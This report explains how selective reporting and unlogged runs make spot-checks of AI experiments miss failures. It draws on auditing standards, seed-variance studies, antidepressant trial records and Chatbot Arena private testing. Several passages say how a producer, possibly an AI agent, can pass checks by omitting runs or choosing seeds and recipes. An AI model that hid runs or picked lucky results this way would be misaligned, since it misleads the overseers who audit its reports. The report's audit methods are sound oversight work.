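# Selective reporting and unlogged runs: why spot-checks of AI experiments miss them, and how a list of runs can be audited

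## What does a spot-check test, and what can be missing before it begins?

Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results of a piece of research. Even when every published number is correct, the reader still gets a false picture of the whole. Psychology and medicine have long had this problem. It matters in AI safety because the companies that build AI systems also run most of the experiments on whether those systems are safe, and outsiders learn about the experiments mainly from the companies' own reports.

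In a typical experiment, researchers test whether a new training method makes a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, less likely to mislead people. They train a copy of the model with the new method, give it several hundred test questions, and compare its number of deceptive answers with the original model's. Then they change a setting and repeat the process, often dozens of times. A *run* is one training job, evaluation or analysis with fixed code, data and settings. One of those settings is the *seed*, a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different result, which is one reason a project can contain so many runs.

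The *producer* makes the runs and reports the results. It may be a person, a laboratory or an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks by itself. The *checker* is an outside party that tests the producer's report, such as a government institute or an independent evaluation group. Checkers usually do *spot-checks*, in which they take a sample of the reported runs and either re-run each one or inspect its records.

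Checkers work from samples because repeating a training job takes roughly as much computing as the company originally used. They also need the code, the data and often the model itself, which the company keeps on its own machines. Financial auditors face a similar constraint. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the US rules for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* justifies sampling as a trade-off between the cost and time of examining everything and the harm that a wrong conclusion would do. That trade-off seldom requires an auditor to examine every item.

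Statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the *sampling frame*. For a checker of AI experiments, the frame is typically the table of results in the report or an export from the producer's experiment log, and the producer wrote both. *Completeness* means that the list includes everything it should, and the list can already be incomplete before the checker picks any runs.

### An invented example

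In a hypothetical case, a team tests a training method meant to make a language model deceive less. It does 60 runs, varying the seed, the length of training and the mix of training examples. In 40 runs, the trained model deceives less often than the original. In the other 20, it deceives as often or more often. The team's report describes only the 40 successful runs, so a reader will conclude that the method worked in every run, when it failed in a third of them. A checker has enough computing power to repeat 10 runs.

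The 20 failures are *omitted runs*, which the team made but did not report. Some may still be in the team's own log, and a checker who obtains the log can find these by comparing it with the report. Others may be missing from the log too, because somebody deleted the entry or started the job outside the usual software. These are *unlogged runs*, and the comparison will not find them.

A team can leave out runs without anyone lying. A researcher may have decided that the failed runs contained a bug or were only pilots. Leaving out a run is sometimes reasonable, since a job that crashed after a minute provides no evidence about the training method. But a checker can't judge whether an exclusion was reasonable without knowing about it.

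### Three ways for a true report to mislead

Omission within a project is easy to confuse with two better-known problems, and the remedies differ.

The *file-drawer effect* is the distortion that arises when unfavourable results stay unpublished. The name goes back to the psychologist Rosenthal (1979), whose paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* starts from the observation that nobody can tell how many studies in a field researchers have conducted but never reported. He described an extreme case. Researchers conventionally accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. So if 100 teams study an effect that does not exist, about five of them will find it by chance. If only those five publish, the journals will contain five studies that agree with one another and are all wrong. Whole studies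 are missing in this case, conducted by teams that may never have heard of one another, and each published report can still be a complete account of its own project. In the invented example, the file-drawer effect would occur if several other laboratories had tried the same training method, found it useless and published nothing, which no audit of this one team could reveal.

*Forking paths* are choices of analysis that would have been different if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write y for the data, φ for the choices that go into an analysis (which cases to exclude, which comparison to make) and T for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). A researcher who "fishes" computes J tests, T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. Gelman and Loken argue that most of the trouble comes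 from an intermediate case, in which the researcher computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but the choices depend on the data. People who work this way can truthfully deny having fished, and tend to infer that their result is as good as a planned one.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a psychology paper that linked men's views on redistributing wealth to their arm circumference in combination with their social status. In the American data, the link was not significant on the scale the researchers had used in Denmark. It became significant once they dropped two survey items as unreliable in a US context. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have made perfect sense, but they object that it depended on the data, so the usual calculation of how often chance would give such a result no longer holds. The team in the invented example would take a forking path if it looked at its models'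 answers and then decided not to count evasive replies as deception, when it would have counted them if the trained models had evaded less.

A complete list of runs would expose omitted analyses, but not a forking path. An analysis is a run too, so a researcher who searches through J analyses and reports one has left J − 1 runs off the list. A researcher on a forking path has left nothing off, because the alternative analyses never took place. Re-running the team's code won't help much either, since the code already contains the choice of analysis. However, a re-run with new seeds produces new answers, and a choice tailored to the old answers may do less well on them.

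Runs omitted from an otherwise true report are in one respect the easiest of these problems to address, because they are real events inside a single project. Computers executed a definite number of them, each at a definite time and cost. But the usual method, the spot-check, cannot find them.

### What ten re-runs can and cannot find

Suppose for a moment that the team also misreported 4 of its 40 runs, stating a larger drop in deception than it had measured. The checker picks 10 of the 40 at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. There are C(40, 10) possible samples, and C(36, 10) of them avoid all four misreported runs. The probability that the sample includes at least one is therefore

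1 − C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70.

That is a good return on ten re-runs, and it grows quickly with more of them. The omitted runs behave differently.

| Reported runs that the checker re-runs | Chance of including at least one of the 4 misreported runs | Chance of including any of the 20 omitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0 |
| 20 | 95% | 0 |
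| 30 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 40 | 100% | 0 |

The middle column gives the chance of picking a misreported run. The chance of recognising it is slightly lower, because if the re-run uses a new seed, a small exaggeration can fall within the ordinary variation between seeds. Still, a producer who does not know in advance which runs the checker will pick takes a serious risk by misreporting four of them. Leaving twenty runs off the list carries no such risk, because the checker picks 10 runs from the 40 that are listed. Even re-running all 40 would not test an omitted run.

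The spot-check found no failures because the list of runs was incomplete. If the team had listed all 60 runs, the same random check of 10 would have included at least one of the 20 failures with probability 1 − C(40, 10) / C(60, 10), or about 98.9%.

If the re-runs use the original seeds, a clean spot-check gives no evidence about whether runs were omitted. The checker would get the same ten results whether the team had made 40, 60 or 400 runs. Re-running with new seeds can give indirect grounds for suspicion if the reported successes were partly due to luck, but it still cannot put an omitted run in the sample.

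Survey statisticians know this as a general rule. *Survey Coverage* (1990), from the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, states that when units are missing from the frame, "no examination of any sample from the frame will reveal" what the missing part is like. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* distinguishes the target population, the set of units about which somebody wants information, from the frame that gives access to them. In the invented example, the target population is 60 runs and the frame holds 40, so the undercoverage is one third.

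Undercoverage that large occurs in real surveys. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology estimated that the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, missed 23% of Hispanic males aged 14 and over. The resulting error depends on how much the missing units differ from the listed ones, and the committee warned that researchers often extend their conclusions to the missing part on the tenuous assumption that it resembles the rest. Official surveys commonly miss units for mundane reasons, such as a business being too new to appear in the register, but the committee thought that even units missed this way could differ from the others. The assumption is even weaker in the invented example, where runs were left out because they failed.

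### How auditors separate the two questions

Accountants faced the same problem long before anyone audited AI experiments, and their rules address it. A company's ledger can be wrong because it includes sales that never happened or because it omits debts the company owes. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* covers these errors under separate assertions by management. "Existence or occurrence" means that the assets and liabilities exist and that the recorded transactions happened. "Completeness" means that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them.

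An auditor tests the two assertions in opposite directions. To test existence, the auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for the evidence behind it, such as an invoice or a delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the evidence and looks for the entry. The PCAOB's sampling standard states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes them. For example, the auditor can sample shipping documents to find sales that a company shipped but never recorded, or sample later payments to find purchases missing from the accounts.

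The same point appears in international auditing standards as "direction of testing". *ISA (NZ) 500 Audit Evidence* (2011), the version of the international standard published by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), uses money owed to suppliers as an example. To check whether a company has overstated these debts, an auditor can test the recorded ones. Testing recorded debts is not relevant to whether the company has understated them, so for that the auditor should examine later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements and records of deliveries that match no invoice. The standard adds that evidence for one assertion is no substitute for evidence for another. A company that wants to look healthy has reason to overstate its sales and understate its debts, so its auditors need to test in both directions. A producer who wants a training method to look good similarly has reason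 to overstate its successes and understate its failures.

Auditors call the kind of failure in the right-hand column of the table "nonsampling risk". "Sampling risk" is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a test of every item would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the choice of a procedure that does not suit the purpose. In the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, the PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. In its example, an auditor asks customers to confirm the debts in the company's books, but cannot rely on their replies to reveal debts that the books leave out. Re-running all 40 reported experiments to learn whether there were more than 40 is the same mistake.

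Auditors therefore have to check that a population is complete before they sample it. The XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011) defines the population as the set of data from which the auditor selects the sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. These must be the same set, so the standard also expects the auditor to obtain evidence that the population is complete. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test that information's accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. When an auditor divides a population into groups and samples only one of them, the XRB allows conclusions about that group alone. By that standard, the checker in the invented example can draw conclusions only about the 40 reported runs, not the whole project.

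The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is consulting on changes to these rules on audit evidence until 15 December 2026. The proposals do not conflict with the idea. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would put more weight on the purpose of each audit procedure.

Re-running a reported experiment starts from an entry on the producer's list of runs and checks it against the evidence. A test in the other direction, which this report calls *reverse sampling*, would start from traces that runs leave behind, such as stored model files or computing bills, and check whether the list includes the run that left each trace. Census offices do something similar. According to Statistics Canada's *Demographic Documents*, the agency has estimated how many people its censuses miss since 1961 by taking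 a sample of people independent of the current census and finding out which of them the census failed to count.

How well the auditors' method carries over to AI experiments depends on who holds records of the runs. Customers and suppliers keep their own records of a company's sales and purchases, and the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. If a run uses rented computers, the owner of the machines sends a bill, which serves as an outside record. There may be no such record if the producer uses its own machines, and the checker then has to look for omitted runs in files that the producer also controls.

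## When does re-running a reported experiment expose selection?

A checker without outside records can still learn something about omitted runs from the reported ones. A team that reports only its best results has selected partly for luck, which tends not to repeat. Whether a re-run reveals the selection depends on what the checker changes.

An exact re-run uses the same code, data, settings and seed. A new-seed re-run changes only the seed. A re-run under changed conditions changes something more substantial, such as the model or the set of test questions.

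In the invented example, the team reported 40 successful runs and left out 20 failures. Suppose the failures were bad luck, and any of the team's settings would fail with a third of all seeds. Ten exact re-runs of reported runs would all succeed, but ten re-runs with new seeds would have about a 98% chance (1 − (2/3)¹⁰) of including at least one failure. Suppose instead that the method fails whenever training goes on too long, and that the 20 omitted runs were the long ones. Ten re-runs of the reported settings would all succeed, even with new seeds. The checker would find the failures only by training for longer than the team reported.

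### Repeating the run exactly

An exact re-run can show that the stated code produces the stated number, but not whether that number was the best of ten runs, because the best run is just as repeatable as the worst.

Even an exact re-run seldom matches the original to the last digit. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on the hardware and the workload. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of differing answers to the same prompt is variation in how many requests the machine processes together.

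In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of simultaneous requests. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the seed should have made no difference. In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation was about 1 point on a larger test, and the variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

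Training can magnify such differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice, changing one starting value the second time by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two copies' accuracy differed by 10 points, although both ended near 90%. Over 100 runs, GPU rounding alone produced almost as much variation in final accuracy as new random starting values. If that held for every training job, an "exact" re-run would be a new random draw and could expose a lucky result by accident.

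More recent evidence from language models points the other way. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the result, but much less than using a new seed did. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports same-seed repeats of language-model training that ended within 0.0029 of the original loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.0082 between seeds, though with a different model and data. A checker can test how closely a particular experiment repeats by running it twice with the same seed.

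Sometimes an exact re-run is impossible. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most of the commercial providers it covered, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not let outside users set a seed. Anyone who tests those models through the public interface gets a new random sample each time.

### Changing the seed

Suppose a training method does nothing. Its runs' scores still vary around the original model's score with standard deviation σ. A team that tries N seeds and reports the best score will seem to have found an improvement, which grows with N. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that higher is better.

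| Seeds the team tried | Average lead of the best run over the true average | Chance that at least one run passes a test at the 5% level | Chance that one new-seed run scores below the reported run | Chance that four new-seed runs all score below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 23% | 83% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 40% | 91% | 71% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 64% | 95% | 83% |

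The third column is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, the usual formula for multiple testing. It applies to both 20 seeds and 20 unrelated hypotheses, provided the tests are independent. The last two columns are N/(N + 1) and N/(N + 4), because every run, old or new, is equally likely to be the highest.

If σ is 2 percentage points and the team tried ten seeds, its best run will, on average, show deception falling by 3.1 points. A run with a new seed will show no change on average, but a single run could easily differ from that by 2 points, and about 6% of the time it would show a drop of 3.1 points or more. The average of four new-seed runs has a standard deviation of σ/√4, or 1 point. The reported drop is about three of these standard deviations too large, a gap that bad luck in the re-runs is unlikely to explain. Four runs are therefore usually enough to show that 3.1 points overstates the method's effect.

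Re-running a reported experiment gives only limited evidence of whether the team selected its result. If the team made one run and reported it, a new run would score lower half the time, and four new runs would all score lower a fifth of the time. If the team instead reported the best of ten runs, one lower score would be 1.8 times as likely, and four lower scores would be 3.6 times as likely. Further re-runs soon stop helping, because the checker still has only one reported number to judge. Even a checker who knew the true average exactly, and was willing to wrongly suspect 5% of honest teams, would catch only 40% of teams that reported the best of ten runs.

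Evidence of selection builds up faster when a report contains many results. If a team ran ten experiments and reported the best of ten seeds for each, one new run of each experiment would score lower than the reported result in all ten about 39% of the time. For an honest team, that would happen about 0.1% of the time.

None of this works unless the checker knows σ. A shortfall of 3.1 points in the average of four runs is striking if σ is 2, but unremarkable if σ is 6. The four re-runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval for the true σ of 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured value. The producer's own figure may also be unreliable. If a team tries ten seeds and presents the best three as its "three seeds", their average is about 1.07σ too high. The three results also look too consistent, because the gap between the best and the worst averages 0.88σ, compared with 1.69σ for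 three unselected runs.

One defence is to take the choice of seeds away from the producer. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs, on fixed seeds that the agent could not change, beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The agent could still pick among recipes, however. In a hundred independent attempts with useless recipes, at least one would pass by luck about 10% of the time.

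### How much do seeds matter in language-model experiments?

In many recent experiments, scores vary between random seeds by as much as the reported improvements. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek and compared several training recipes. They then repeated one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

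They also worked out how many seeds a sound comparison would have needed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points for σ, that means about 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. By the arithmetic in the table, the best of ten runs of a useless change would look 6.8 points better than average at that spread. The real bonus may be smaller, since their scores look more like an occasional collapse than a bell curve. Three runs also say little about σ, and their 95% interval for it stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

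Safety measurements also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on harmless data, five times each with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models then fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a team that picked its seed could have exaggerated or understated the effect but not reversed it.

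The spread is often smaller than in these cases. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tested whether AI agents can improve language models, reports standard deviations over three training seeds that mostly lie between 1 and 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9. The spread also depends on the measure. In the Greek experiment, the three models' scores differed widely, but all three models reasoned in Greek almost every time. A checker therefore has to estimate σ for the particular experiment being checked.

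Whether a re-run exposes selection also depends on which seed the checker changes, because training and testing a model involve separate random choices. If a team trained ten models and released the luckiest, a checker who retests that model will find it just as good as reported. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of the same model on the same test, with little randomness in its answers. To expose the selection, the checker has to repeat the training, which takes far more compute.

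Luck in testing alone can change results substantially when the test is short or the model answers more randomly. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most instability on tests of 30 or 40 questions. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), four models answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a different verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in at least one combination. An average over hundreds of prompts is much steadier than the verdict on any one of them, so this variation matters most when a report relies on a few striking examples.

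Hochlehnert and colleagues also give an example of a reported result falling back to the average when re-run. The developers of a model called OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, the first version of OpenRS averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was built on.

### Changing the conditions

Re-running an experiment with new seeds corrects for luck, but a team can also report only the settings in which its method really does work. Those results will hold up under any number of new seeds, and readers will still overestimate how widely the method applies.

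Several of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested had this problem. Oat-Zero, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for good answers, raised one model's average score over ten seeds from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME'24, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME'25, the next year's version of the test. Re-running only the AIME'24 test would have confirmed the gain. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning that the training or its settings had become too closely matched to the older test. The gains also depended on the starting model. Training by reward gave significant gains on some models but almost none on one that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

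Sometimes changing how the questions are asked is enough to reverse a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their retrained models scored lower on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. Because the drop appeared in 12 separate training runs, new seeds would have supported the finding. When they put the same questions in a format that restricted how the models could answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had kept the ability but were expressing it differently in long answers.

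A checker makes such discoveries only by thinking of the right change. Suppose the team in the invented example could have used six models, four sets of test questions and three lengths of training. That makes 72 combinations, and the checker has computing power for ten runs. Nothing in the report indicates which combinations the team tried and dropped. A checker who keeps changing conditions until something fails also has a multiple-testing problem, because even a sound method will fail some tests by chance. The checker should therefore choose the changed conditions before seeing any results, and report the results for all of them.

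### One data set and six possible analyses

Forking paths allow selection even when no run is missing. Suppose the team trains one model and asks it and the original model the same 500 questions. A reviewer marks each answer as honest, deceptive or evasive. The original model gives 100 deceptive and 60 evasive answers, and the trained model gives 84 deceptive and 78 evasive answers.

The team still has to decide how to treat evasive answers. It could count them as not deceptive because they contain nothing false, count them as deceptive because they may hide the truth, or leave them out as unclear. It could also reasonably drop 120 questions that turn out to be ambiguous. Together, these choices allow six analyses of the same answers. The table gives the rate of deception in each model and the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

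| Treatment of evasive answers | All 500 questions | The 380 unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceptive | 20.0% to 16.8%, p = 0.19 | 21.1% to 15.0%, p = 0.03 |
| Deceptive | 32.0% to 32.4%, p = 0.89 | 31.6% to 29.7%, p = 0.58 |
| Left out | 22.7% to 19.9%, p = 0.31 | 23.5% to 17.6%, p = 0.06 |

Only one of the six is significant at the 5% level, and the team may arrive at it without computing the other five. For example, one person reads the answers, notices that the trained model's deceptive answers are often to ambiguous questions, and decides that those questions are unfair. Another argues that declining to answer isn't lying. The team then computes one p-value and reports it, along with a full description of both decisions.

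Re-running the code on the same answers will give p = 0.03 again, and a complete list of runs will show only the analysis the team reported. To expose the problem, the checker needs the 500 pairs of answers and has to try the other five analyses on them.

Deciding on a hypothesis beforehand does not prevent this. Gelman and Loken discuss the psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed to have found extrasensory perception in students. The students did better than chance at predicting where erotic pictures would appear, but not other pictures. Bem replied that he had planned to test erotic pictures from the start. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt him, but pointed out that he could also have explained worse-than-chance results with his theory, since arousal might interfere with the ability.

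In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how much such freedom can matter by generating 15,000 random datasets with no true effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two groups. They checked how often at least one of several ordinary analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two related measures or their average | 9.5% |
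| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Testing three conditions and reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The simulated researcher tries every analysis, so a complete list of runs would have revealed the search. Someone who runs only one analysis, chosen after looking at the data, would reach 60.7% only by always guessing correctly which analysis would succeed, so for them that figure is an upper limit.

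Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment and reported truthfully that students became almost a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" (p = 0.040). Their first account omitted a third song, about ten other questions they had asked, and their checks of the results after roughly every ten participants. It did mention that they had adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. They propose that researchers report every condition and measure, and give the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They concede that this would not reveal whole experiments that a researcher never reported.

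### What else can make a re-run fail

A failed re-run does not prove that the producer selected the result. Simmons and colleagues warn that failures to replicate are "never conclusive", because a null result has many possible causes. One is chance, since even when a producer runs an experiment once and reports it honestly, the result has a 50% chance of being better than the next run's.

A re-run can also score lower because its set-up differs from the original in a way nobody recorded. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, one model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points, even though they averaged over several seeds. Switching between two standard testing programs left one model's score unchanged at 26.6% but moved another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. The temperature, the wording of the prompt and the maximum answer length also affected scores,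 and developers of competing models had used different values for several of these settings. A checker who has to guess one of them could get a lower score even if the original report was honest. Before suspecting selection, the checker can ask the producer to repeat the original run on the checker's machines. If the original seed no longer gives the original score there, the set-up has changed.

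Even a clear fall back to the average doesn't show who did the selecting. If ten laboratories each try a useless method once and only the one with the best score publishes (the file-drawer effect), that score will be 1.54σ too high on average, just as if one laboratory had tried ten seeds and hidden nine. Re-runs with new seeds will give the same results in both cases, so to tell them apart, the checker has to find out how many runs the publishing laboratory made.

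## How much do omitted results distort a record?

Outsiders seldom learn how many experiments a laboratory has run. But in a few cases a regulator, a funding programme or a website had a list, and researchers could compare it with what the public saw.

A short formula gives the size of the distortion in an average. Let s be the share of experiments missing from the public record, M the average result of the reported ones and m the average result of the missing ones. The true average is (1 − s)M + sm, so the record overstates it by

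M − [(1 − s)M + sm] = s(M − m).

In the invented example, 20 of the 60 runs were omitted, so s is one third. If deception fell by an average of 6 points in the 40 reported runs and rose by an average of 1 point in the 20 omitted runs, the average drop across all 60 is 3.7 points, and the report overstates it by 1/3 × 7, or 2.3 points. If the omitted runs had shown the same average drop as the reported ones, the reported average would have been correct no matter how many runs were omitted.

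### Antidepressants and the regulator's list

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register the trials supporting its application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It states in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and later submits the results with the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the company if they found none.

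The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure the company had named in advance. Journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive (48 of 51), while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive (38 of 74).

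Missing trials explain only about half of that gap. If every article had agreed with the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have looked positive. The rest of the gap came from 11 articles that presented a different, favourable result in place of the planned one. Nine of them left out the planned result altogether. A checker who compared the published articles with the companies' original plans could have caught all 11, but would have learned nothing about the 22 trials with no article.

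The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured strength as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The unpublished trials had 27% of the patients, so the formula gives an overstatement of 0.27 × (0.37 − 0.15), or about 0.06, which matches the difference between 0.37 and 0.31. The other 0.04 of the 0.10 gap came from how the articles reported their trials. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect.

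Readers of the journals would have struggled to notice the missing trials. A common test for missing studies is the funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision. Small studies vary more by chance, so if the disappointing ones are missing, the small studies that remain look better than the large ones. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes 12 funnel plots of the published trials of these drugs, and none visibly shows that pattern. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

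### Did reporting improve?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the FDA's list | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published as not positive | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
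| Other trials published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials not published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Average effect size, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals reported the newer trials more accurately, perhaps partly because the law and many journals had begun to require companies to register trials publicly. The overstatement fell from 0.10 to 0.05, but it fell less as a share of the drugs' true effect, from about a third to about a fifth. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that comparison leaves out many disappointing results, because the FDA approves the doses that do well in trials.

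Reporting also varied sharply between drugs. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, journals reported every trial accurately, including the negative ones. For vilazodone, they published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data, even though the FDA figure excludes one of the negative trials because of the doses it tested. The average for the four drugs therefore overstates the distortion for vortioxetine and greatly understates it for vilazodone.

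### Who leaves the results out?

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could distinguish withholding from rejection. They followed experiments in Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of Americans. Researchers compete for places, and reviewers judge each proposal before the experiment takes place, so weak design is unlikely to explain why a study went unpublished.

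The programme's archive listed 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for a paper on each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found no paper. They could classify 221 experiments by result. A result was "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and "null" if they supported few or none.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published | Published, as a share of those written up |
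|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |

Strong results were three times as likely as null results to be published. Almost all of that difference arose before researchers submitted papers to journals. Among experiments that researchers had written up, the chance of publication was not significantly related to the result, although only 17 of those experiments had null results. The unpublished papers in the fourth column may include some that researchers never submitted, as well as those that journals rejected.

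Franco and colleagues measured the distortion only as a change in the proportions of results and did not compare effect sizes. Null results made up 22% of all the experiments but 9% of the published ones, while strong results made up 41% of all the experiments and 53% of the published ones. The researchers relied on each author's own description of the result, but a separate analysis showed that even a high rate of misclassification would not have changed the finding.

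Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they thought no journal would want it, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers had no way of knowing about the larger experiments that had produced null results.

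None of these authors describes intending to deceive, yet together their decisions removed most of the null results. Franco and colleagues expected omission to be at least as common elsewhere in social science, because researchers who have competed for an expensive sample have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. A training run that a team can repeat overnight is much easier to abandon. When an AI company publishes a report on its own website, no editor is involved, so any selection must happen inside the company.

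### Private tests on a public AI ranking

The closest thing to such a list in machine learning comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Companies can test unreleased models there under code names.

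For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and counted each company's code-named models. Meta had 27, all of them in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 in a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Academic laboratories had none.

These counts show how many private tests took place but not how the models scored, so Singh and colleagues had to estimate the gain from picking the best one. Their paper reports inconsistent results from simulation, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097,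 with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed the estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can keep the higher of two scores.

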